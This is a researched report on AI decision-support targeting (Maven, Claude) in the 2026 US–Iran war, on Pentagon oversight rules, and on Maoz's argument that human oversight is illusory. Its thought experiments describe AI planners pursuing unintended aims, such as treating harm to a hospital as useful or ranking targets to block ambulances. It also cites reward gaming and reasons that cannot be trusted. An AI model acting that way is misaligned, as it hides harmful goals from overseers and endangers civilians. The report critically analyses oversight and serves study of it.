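# Human oversight of AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war, and the argument that it is an illusion

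## How AI-assisted targeting worked in the Iran war

During the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used artificial intelligence to help find and rank targets and plan strikes, and their commander said that people would always make the final decisions. The neuroscientist Uri Maoz disputed the value of this assurance in an essay published by MIT Technology Review on 16 April 2026, arguing that keeping "humans in the loop" of military AI is an illusion because the people who approve strikes do not understand how the systems reach their outputs. How far his argument applies to this war depends partly on which steps towards a strike were carried out by software and which by people.

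### The war and its scale

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was ten times as many as the United States could have struck before it had the Maven Smart System (Maven), according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven is a targeting and data-fusion platform that the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon.

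In an interview published on 27 March, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Maven, cited a military figure of 7,800 targets (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). On 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000. That total included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, together well under half of it, according to Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House called all 13,000 legitimate military targets, but The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based monitoring group, has recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths, according to Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics and Peace. The deadliest incident was a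 strike on a girls' school in the southern city of Minab on the first day of the war.

A ceasefire followed but did not hold. In late June US forces hit Iranian coastal targets after an attack on a commercial vessel, and the two governments then agreed again to stop (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*). Ten days later they were fighting again, and on 9 July each side claimed to have hit dozens of targets in 48 hours (Yeung and Lendon, 2026, *The US is striking Iran again*). That same month Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the American campaign, told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources, cited by O'Connor. In late July, after two nights without American strikes, Iran announced a halt to its own retaliation (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Iran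 says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire*).

The first 38 days of the war matter most for AI targeting because the rate of strikes was highest then. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November 2026, but by early December the United States was relying mainly on a naval blockade. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that CENTCOM said on 3 December it had redirected 163 commercial vessels, and that Iran claimed another tanker had struck a mine in the strait.

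### Who decides, and what counts as a weapon

Public argument about military AI often treats different kinds of human oversight as the same. A system has a *human in the loop* if it cannot act until a person approves each action. Some Ukrainian attack drones work this way. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Military Times article (Livingstone, 2026), quotes the director of the drone company Aero Center as saying that an operator always commands the final impact. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships is an old example. In automatic mode, it tracks and fires at incoming missiles, and a sailor can order it to stop.

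*In the loop* and *on the loop* describe a person's role, while two other terms describe the equipment. A *decision-support system*, such as Maven, is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions but does not itself release a weapon. An *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on, and Vision of Humanity describes an upgraded version that can choose targets by itself from preset categories. A weapon's capabilities do not determine how soldiers use it. Militaries usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, which also cites reports that Ukrainian forces have let some strike without approval in the last stage of flight.

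US forces use Maven with a human in the loop. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that this separates Maven from so-called killer robots, but that its detections narrow the gap by letting people take a smaller part in targeting. A person can be able to refuse a target and still have contributed very little to choosing it.

### What Maven consists of

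The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects, because its cameras recorded far more than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project, then let its contract lapse after employees protested. Palantir took over the larger design, a digital map of the battlefield on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and aim at them. Manson traces this design to the project's first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor. The platform that grew out of it combines three kinds of software with different jobs.

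Computer vision finds and labels objects in pictures. It learns from images that people have labelled. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 of these images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. A possible target in a satellite or drone feed appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. The models also give each detection a confidence score.

The workflow software consists of the map and the tools around it. In 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the platform had replaced eight or nine systems, and that staff had moved detections between them by hand. Little of this is what most people would call AI, but it probably accounts for much of the time saved. Cukor recalled that before such tools, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data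 and 3 per cent analysing it.

Palantir also connects Maven to a language model, which reads and writes text, through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. During the opening campaign, the model was Anthropic's Claude. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's vision models, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, so on most days they struck far fewer targets than Maven could process.

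### One target, from database to strike

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, following Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes a process that begins in peacetime, when a commander asks for options in some scenario. The command's intelligence directorate uses satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Identifying a site, establishing what it is used for and preparing it for a possible strike is called target development. For fixed sites, such as a coastal radar station that American analysts have known about for years, people do most of this work. Former military officials interviewed in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described lists that had grown over decades, with thousands of people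 gathering the intelligence and military lawyers scrutinising the results.

Officers call a site on such a list a deliberate target. A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel on the second day of the war is a dynamic target, and no one has prepared a file on it. According to Albergotti, the military designed its targeting AI mostly to find dynamic targets.

When a war starts, Maven puts the radar station on its map. It combines the database entry with current radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, and computer vision may label vehicles or antennas at the site. An analyst is supposed to confirm those labels. Human reviewers look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly ask for a further check, in which software compares satellite images from different dates to find changes. According to Albergotti,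 the software made this comparison only when a person had already seen a reason to ask for it.

Users can then have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, Klare writes. The radar station might rank first because aircraft have to pass it. People still have to decide what the strikes are for. The command's plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, which determines which targets count as important. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the systems mainly produce as many high-value targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring victory.

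A specialist known as a weaponeer then matches the target with an available munition. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or other units and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The staff also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the strike would do to civilians and civilian buildings. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists such estimates among the tasks that AI-enabled tools support. Errors in the database carry over into the estimate. If a school next to the radar station is listed as a barracks, the estimate will count no schoolchildren inside it, however good the calculation. RUSI's researchers consider it unclear how much human oversight there was over these functions in Iran.

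A military lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strike. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, reviews the package and either authorises it or sends it up the chain. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out that the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, makes commanders the final approval authority. Cooper said of the Iran campaign, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes him and adds that it remains unclear how far the military used Maven in Iran.

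After approval, the operations staff write the order that assigns the strike to a unit, and a crew launches the weapon. When a target comes up at short notice, much of this can happen on one screen. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, compares the available weapons, orders the strike and watches the result. Software then processes the damage reports and can produce a new list of targets within minutes. Maven does not fire weapons itself, but it supplies the information that the next person relies on at almost every step.

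### What Claude did

Accounts conflict on Claude's role. In the more modest accounts, it does clerical work. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents, and Vision of Humanity says it puts intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Defense One calls it an add-on, because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate language models. It reports that Claude helps coordinate the other modules but does not itself recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

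Other writers describe a much larger role for Claude. Livingstone says it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure is suspect because it matches the number of targets US forces struck that day, which suggests that someone credited one component with the output of the whole campaign. It is also hard to reconcile with the target lists that people had been building for decades.

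The term "points of interest" in the New York Times report dates from 2022, when American officers were passing locations to Ukraine and wanted a name for anything just short of the legal definition of a target. Kraus notes that such a package often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise position, and that Ukrainian forces could fire on it. A CENTCOM spokesperson told Manson that AI tools help generate points of interest in the Iran war too. So the statement that Claude creates no targets could be true even if Claude helped find objects that US forces later struck, as long as it did not formally designate them as targets.

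Palantir's own documents, which CSIS reviewed, describe tools that let Maven's users question a language model about files they have uploaded, set up interactive assistants, and build new functions without writing code. A former technology chief for Maven at the NGA told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections, pick out patterns over time, and help analysts develop courses of action. This is good evidence of what the tools can do, but which of them CENTCOM's staff used on Iranian targets, and how often, is not public. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, so its place in Maven was already under threat when the war began.

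### How accurate the software is

Articles about the war often repeat old accuracy figures for Maven. The system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone cites these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They may not reflect the accuracy of the version used in 2026.

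Earlier results varied widely with the setting. In Project Maven's first years, more than half of its detections were wrong. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. An experimental Air Force system, separate from Maven, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. An officer could not have used that score to tell when the system was likely to be wrong.

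Newer evidence of this kind is scarce. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the Army's exercises in 2023 and 2024, but the measure it gives from those exercises is productivity, and it gives no error rate with it. A cell of about 20 people matched the output of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Aero Center's director told Livingstone that automatic targeting works well against targets without camouflage, and Livingstone writes that this may apply to Iran's fixed bases.

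Even a current figure would be incomplete, because these tests measure whether software recognises an object, such as a truck or a person. A model could label every roof in a photograph correctly without establishing whether the buildings are still military.

### Three roles for AI, checked against the record

Maoz's essay gives AI three jobs in this war: generating targets, coordinating missile interception and guiding swarms of drones. The record supports them unequally.

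There is good evidence that AI helped generate targets. CENTCOM acknowledges that AI helps produce points of interest, and Klare reports senior officials saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. But people had already listed many fixed sites before the war, and the software only retrieved, ranked and matched those. Cooper's warning in July that the list was nearly exhausted also suggests that faster processing had not given CENTCOM an endless supply of targets worth hitting.

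The public evidence on missile interception is thin. CSIS, Klare and RUSI each describe Maven's functions in detail, but none mentions it directing interceptors against incoming missiles. Air defence has relied on automation for decades, and the computers in Patriot batteries and Aegis warships routinely calculate intercepts. If Maoz means these systems, his claim is very likely true, but his objection to opaque systems applies less to them because their core software follows rules that engineers wrote.

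The claim about drone swarms looks weakest. In March 2026, with the war a month old, Manson described American autonomous drones as still in development. Automatic target recognition had not succeeded on them, and two secret programmes, one for an aerial drone launched from ships and one for armed jet skis, were not ready. The Pentagon was running a $100 million prize contest for swarms that would respond to spoken commands, which suggests that it did not yet have them in routine use. Development has since become a higher priority. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September to oversee drones and AI. The command is meant for future operations, so its creation is not evidence that a swarm flew over Iran in the spring.

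### Israel's use of AI

Much less is publicly known about Israel's part of the campaign. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council in late November that the United States and Israel had turned AI into an instrument of aggression in this war and the June 2025 war. In the remarks O'Connor quotes, he did not name any Israeli system or particular strike.

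The detailed reporting on Israeli targeting software concerns Gaza. The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel there to select buildings and other structures, and one called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants, at one point as many as 37,000. Analysts who accepted a recommendation passed it to a more senior intelligence officer, who could confirm the strike. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Chatham House quotes the military as saying that "information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

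Given its experience in Gaza, the Israeli military probably used similar tools against Iran. But software that rates Gaza's residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group cannot be applied directly to air bases and missile sites a thousand kilometres away. The Gaza accounts also cannot establish which systems Israeli analysts used in 2026, or how closely anyone checked the results.

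## The argument that human oversight is an illusion

Uri Maoz is an associate professor of cognitive and computational neuroscience at Chapman University in California, according to his Scientific American contributor page, *Uri Maoz*. He studies how people form intentions and act on them. He leads a $7.04 million research project on free will that involves 17 universities, according to Chapman University's *Do We Control Our Actions?* In March 2025 he wrote an opinion piece arguing that neuroscientists should set a high bar for evidence against free will. In his essay on the Iran war, he takes a question from this field, what an agent meant to do, and applies it to machines.

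### The premises

Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War*, argues from four premises to a conclusion:

1. The Pentagon's guidelines on human oversight assume that the people overseeing AI systems understand how those systems work.
2. Advanced AI systems are black boxes. People can see what goes in and what comes out, but even the developers cannot interpret what happens in between.
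3. When a system gives reasons for its output, those reasons are not always trustworthy.
4. An advanced system interprets its instructions, so it can meet an objective in a way that nobody meant.
5. Therefore, a person's approval does not ensure that the person controls what the system does.

The first premise is about the wording of official documents, and the second and third are about the state of AI research. The argument depends most on the fourth. An officer doesn't need to follow the arithmetic of a route-planning program if it reliably finds the shortest road. Premises 2 and 3 imply that an operator could fail to notice that a system was pursuing the wrong goal, and premise 4 gives a reason to think that a system might pursue one.

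Maoz uses the term *intention gap* for the difference between what an AI system is pursuing and what its operators meant it to do. Computer scientists knew of such cases long before the war. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. They wanted it to finish the race, but it earned points by going in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished.

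Ascribing intent to artificial agents is contentious, as Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, use the word "intention" for a profile of behaviour, without implying consciousness. That sense is enough for Maoz's argument, which requires only that a system's choices follow some aim and that the aim can differ from the one its users had in mind.

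Premise 4 fits some parts of Maven better than others. A computer-vision model that labels a truck in a satellite image can be wrong, but it does not choose a means to an end. The algorithm that recommends aircraft has a little room to choose. A language model that helps analysts develop courses of action has much more, because the request is in ordinary words and many plans could satisfy it. How much of the Iran campaign the premise covers depends on how often CENTCOM's staff used a language model this way, which is not public.

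### Competition and autonomy

Maoz adds that competition pushes both sides in a conflict towards more autonomy. If one side's weapons act at machine speed, the other side's commanders have a reason to stop waiting for people to approve each action.

The war in Ukraine gives this prediction some support. *The Real Skynet Trap* (Thorne, 2026) cites Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which said in August 2026 that its forces were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision. Russia has also adopted such systems. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that were completely beyond their operators' control. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and according to intelligence there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this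 the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

In Ukraine, radio jamming by both armies creates pressure for autonomy, as well as the opponent's AI, because a drone that can find its own target still works after it loses contact with its pilot. In the Iran war, Iran is not known to have had anything comparable to Maven, and American commanders wanted speed largely because mobile launchers can fire and hide within minutes. The United States is nonetheless increasing autonomy. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an article from the National Defense University, describes American military AI as already ranging from tools for analysing data to systems with much greater autonomy.

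Competition is also a separate worry from opacity. The worry is that competition will lead armies to take people out of the loop, whereas the numbered argument is that people in the loop achieve little.

### The munitions store and the children's hospital

Maoz illustrates the intention gap with a thought experiment. An AI system recommends a strike on a munitions store. It displays a 92 per cent chance of success, a figure that is high because the stored munitions will explode and finish destroying the site. The operator sees a legitimate military target and a high chance of success, and approves the strike. The operator does not know that the explosions will also damage a children's hospital, or that the system counted this damage as a benefit. The damage could be a benefit if, for example, rescue crews went to the hospital and left the military site to burn.

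Some invented numbers make the problem more exact. Suppose the software is comparing two plans. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.85 and harms no civilians. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.92 and hits the hospital. The software gives each plan a score:

score = *p* − λ*h*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *h* is the harm to civilians (0 for plan A and 1 for plan B), and λ is the weight that the software puts on harm. Plan A scores 0.85 whatever λ is. Plan B scores 0.92 − λ, so the software picks it whenever λ is below 0.07.

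| Plan | Chance of success | Harm | Score if λ = 0.05 | Score if λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.92 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

If λ is below 0.07, the software will trade a children's hospital for a gain of seven percentage points in the chance of success. Nobody has to have chosen such a value, because λ is zero if the designers left civilian harm out of the objective. The black box matters to this example because a large neural network may have no single number to look up. Training spreads the equivalent of λ over billions of parameters.

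An operator who sees only "92%" cannot tell whether λ is too low, because the screen would look the same for a plan to hit a different store, in open country, that also had a 92 per cent chance of success. With a λ of 0.10, the software would have chosen plan A and displayed 85 per cent. The operator could not have known from the screen that the lower figure came from the safer system.

However, the fault in this version is an incomplete display, and the operator does not need to know λ to avoid the mistake. If the screen had listed severe damage to a children's hospital next to the 92 per cent, and plan A below it, any competent officer could have refused plan B without understanding how the software works.

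The formula also treats the damage to the hospital only as a harm that the software undervalues. In Maoz's story, the damage helps the plan succeed. Suppose that the explosions alone would give plan B a 0.80 chance of success, and that diverting rescue crews to the hospital raises that to 0.92. Without the diversion, plan B falls below plan A's 0.85 and the software switches to plan A. The damage to the hospital is therefore a means to success and not a side effect. This difference matters legally because the law of war tolerates some incidental harm to civilians but does not allow a commander to damage a working hospital for the advantage it brings.

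Engineers could discover this without looking inside the planner, by comparing its output with and without the hospital on its map. Ward and colleagues similarly define an agent's intention by its reasons for choosing an action, and infer those reasons from its behaviour. But someone has to think of the hospital before they can run the test, and an officer approving a strike will rarely have the means to run it.

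### What a collateral damage estimate would show

An American commander is supposed to see an estimate of civilian harm as well as a success figure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the procedure for making that estimate, and puts hospitals and other medical facilities in the most sensitive category of places to avoid. An analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target, draws its outline, and checks that the rules of engagement allow the strike. The analyst then marks out a hazard area around the target and looks for protected buildings inside it.

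The first pass uses a single radius, meant to cover the effects of nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If the area contains a protected building, the analyst moves on to more detailed calculations for particular weapons and fuses. The process has five levels, and the last produces a casualty estimate. The analyst also has to warn the commander if the available images are 90 or more days old.

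None of these steps depends on why software recommended the target. A hospital next door to the munitions store lies inside the hazard area whether the software missed it, gave it no weight or recommended the target because the strike would destroy it. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out 40 hours of training for the analysts who do this work, ending in a practical and a written examination, each with a pass mark of 80 per cent. CENTCOM runs one of the schools that teach the course. Students learn about automated estimation only after the examinations, and they do not need that lesson to qualify. If the commander receives a separate estimate from such an analyst, the simplest version of Maoz's example fails, because the hospital appears in the file.

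His example still works because the munitions store does its damage by exploding, and the method "does not account for secondary explosions". The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this is because nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage from an exploding weapons cache or fuel tank, and they ask commanders to remain aware of the extra risk. Suppose the bomb is dangerous up to 300 metres away, the hospital is 500 metres away, and the exploding munitions reach 700 metres. The analyst finds nothing protected within 300 metres and correctly reports a low estimate of harm. The commander could then approve the strike with that estimate and a 92 per cent chance of success, and the secondary explosion would still wreck the hospital.

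The 2015 text is no longer in force. The Joint Targeting School refers to a July 2024 edition. Its course still includes a lesson on the method's limitations and exclusions, but the syllabus does not list them. The exclusion of secondary explosions may have been dropped, but the physical difficulty behind it remains.

This version of the example still holds, but it is weak evidence for the intention gap. A planner working from a paper map in 2015 could have made the same mistake. In Maoz's story, the software has calculated how the secondary explosions will affect the hospital, an effect the official method left out. If the software displayed that forecast, the operator would know more than one without AI.

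Two other versions of the argument are harder to dismiss. The first is that the check is not independent. AI-enabled tools now support both target selection and collateral damage estimates, and if both draw on the same software and data, a mistake in the recommendation may reappear in the estimate. The second is that the check is less thorough for dynamic targets. A pilot or forward observer may make a quick "field" estimate for these, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that creates the opportunity for increased risk.

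In the other version, the harm appears only across many strikes. Suppose software has to rank 200 equally useful depots, 50 of them beside roads that ambulances use. If blocked roads add slightly to the disruption the software is maximising, it may put those 50 first. No hospital lies inside any of the hazard areas, so every estimate is low and every approval is reasonable on its own. An officer who reviews one target at a time would not see the pattern, however complete the display for each strike. To find it, someone would have to compare the whole ranking with the alternatives. This case depends more on a hidden aim than the hospital case does, and it supports Maoz's conclusion better. There is no public evidence that it happened in Iran.

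In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentifying the target. That finding predates Maven, and the main cause may have changed since. Still, if the database in the worked example wrongly lists the hospital as a military building, *h* is zero, and the software will choose plan B however large λ is.

### An illusion or a weak safeguard

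The essay's title calls human oversight an illusion. The title on the magazine's Italian site, *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (Maoz, 2026), is broader and calls it an illusion to think that people can intervene in a war based on AI. The essay ends more cautiously, concluding that human oversight "may be more illusion than safeguard".

If a system can pursue something its operators did not intend, and the operators may be unable to tell, then their approval does not guarantee control. These premises support the cautious version of the argument, but they do not show that approval achieves nothing, since few safeguards come with a guarantee.

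Whether human oversight is an imperfect safeguard or an illusion depends on how many bad recommendations people catch. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 would be wrongful to strike. If reviewers reject 40 of those 50, oversight is imperfect but prevents a great deal of harm. If they reject only two, "illusion" is a fair description. All four of Maoz's premises could be true in either case, so they cannot show which is closer to reality. CENTCOM is not known to have published how many of Maven's suggestions its staff rejected in the Iran war, or why.

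People can also catch a machine's mistake without understanding the machine. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. Petrov did not trace the fault through the software, but later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles reported. He had an independent reason to doubt the output and a little time to think. An analyst who knows from another source that a building is a school is in a similar position.

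Knowledge like Petrov's is most useful for catching errors of fact. It would have been less useful against the ranking of 200 depots, where every fact is correct. So the premises do establish that approval offers little protection against this kind of failure. To call oversight as a whole an illusion, Maoz would have to show either that such failures are common or that people are equally bad at catching other kinds.

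His point about competition also fits the cautious version better. The fear that rivals will push each other to remove people from the loop makes sense only if those people's approval prevents some harm.

### Other reasons for doubting oversight

Several critics have reached a conclusion like Maoz's for different reasons. One way to distinguish their arguments from his is to imagine that engineers had solved the opacity problem, so that every system came with an accurate, readable account of how it reached each output.

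Even a perfectly transparent system would give the officer too much information to check. In the AI Now Institute's *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that a model may draw on thousands of data points to reach a conclusion, and that a person could not sift through them all to find out whether it was wrong. A summary would help, but the officer would then be trusting whatever wrote it.

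Speed would remain a problem too. An article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, argued in September that people in future wars will become bottlenecks in systems running at machine speed. It predicts that they will respond by bundling decisions together, deferring too much to recommendations or changing settings without permission, and that this will at best "maintain an illusion of human control". The wording is close to Maoz's, but the article attributes the illusion to the pace of the work.

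Others put the weakness in human psychology. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is about whether people who hand their thinking over to a machine can still exercise the judgement that the law requires. Thorne argues that a system without goals of its own can cause catastrophe if it is wrong and the people in charge trust it. This explanation competes directly with the intention gap. It needs fewer assumptions, and it covers an ordinary misclassification as well as a scheme involving a hospital. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, likewise lists fabricated outputs and misclassifications separately from opaque processes, and adds stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure on the human side.

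An earlier essay in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence policy, argues that systems perform some tasks worse with a person in the loop, and that illusory control can distract from better solutions. Maoz objects that people have too little real control, but if the essay is right, giving them more would sometimes make the results worse.

*The End of the Loop*, a law article (DiNapoli, 2026), cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for the combination of government secrecy and AI opacity. An officer at CENTCOM may be unable to interpret a model but can see its output, the intelligence behind it and the estimate of civilian harm. Legislators, courts and the families of people killed in a strike usually see none of these, and a fully interpretable model would not change that while the files remained classified.

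## What Pentagon rules require of the human

Maoz's first premise is that the Pentagon's guidelines on human oversight assume overseers understand how their AI systems work. The main document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is public and replaced a 2012 version. It governs how the armed forces develop, test and use weapons that can perform some functions without an operator.

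### Directive 3000.09

The directive's central rule is that the design of these weapons must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines the weapons mainly by who selects the target, but it leaves "appropriate" undefined.

Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select its own. A missile aimed at a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it homes in on them without help. A missile instructed to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of equipment does not count as a specific group.

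Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different panel of three must approve it before the military fields it. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review.

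| Kind of weapon | What selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | No |
| Autonomous and supervised, defending bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles | The weapon, while a person can stop it | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | The weapon | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Yes, twice |

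The exemption therefore covers a supervised gun that shoots down rockets but not one that selects attacking soldiers. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the officials apply the review. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

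Weapons that skip the senior review must still pass realistic tests, including against an enemy trying to defeat them, and the testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. This requirement is closely related to Maoz's concern about an intention gap, although time and area are much easier to specify than everything a commander might want a weapon to avoid.

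The armed services must also train operators and commanders to understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. The controls must be readily understandable to a trained operator. Designers must choose technology and data that are open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel". The last requirement is the most demanding, but the relevant personnel could be engineers rather than the officer who approves a strike. An operator can also know a system's limitations without knowing how it reached a particular output.

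### The Pentagon's account of the directive

The directive does not require a human in the loop. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, writes that the loop appears nowhere in the department's policy. A weapon can operate with nobody in the loop if the senior officials approve it or an exemption applies. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, then director of its emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

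The Pentagon now describes the directive differently. When CNN asked the Pentagon in May 2026 for its latest legal guidance on AI in war, an official replied that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official added that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports the exchange, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the same statement. Shortly before the official's reply, Hegseth had told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

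The official's statement misdescribes the directive's text. It could be true in a very broad sense, since people write the software and decide to switch it on. DiNapoli cites an argument by the jurist James Baker that some human is therefore always in the loop. But that would also be true of a drone that hunted for targets for days after launch, so the statement offers little reassurance.

DiNapoli illustrates the ambiguity with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering the car and turning the system on, but only on the loop if it includes just the control of speed and distance. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, evidently meant a narrow loop when he said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

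### Why the directive does not cover Maven

For strikes that US forces planned with Maven in Iran, the directive's scope matters more than its wording on judgment. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven is a decision-support system, so on the ordinary reading the directive does not cover it.

The directive covers the missile that hits the target, but usually as a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. It defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement and has no rule about how the person makes that identification. An officer who accepts the top entry on a computer-generated list has therefore selected a target, as has one who studied the site for a week.

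The rules arguably do cover Maven. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system mentions software that identifies potential targets, cues them to operators and prioritizes selected targets, and Maven does much of this. If the Pentagon treated Maven and the weapons it serves as a single weapon system, the duties on testing, training and explainable technology would apply to it. The senior review still would not apply, as long as operators decided whether to select each target.

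Recent proposals suggest that the Pentagon does not read its directive this way. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends a new definition that would treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A House committee's bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change."

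### Rules that do reach Maven

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles that apply to all of its AI capabilities, including decision-support systems. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable", the principle closest to Maoz's premise, means that relevant personnel should "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", including how engineers developed it and how to operate it. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

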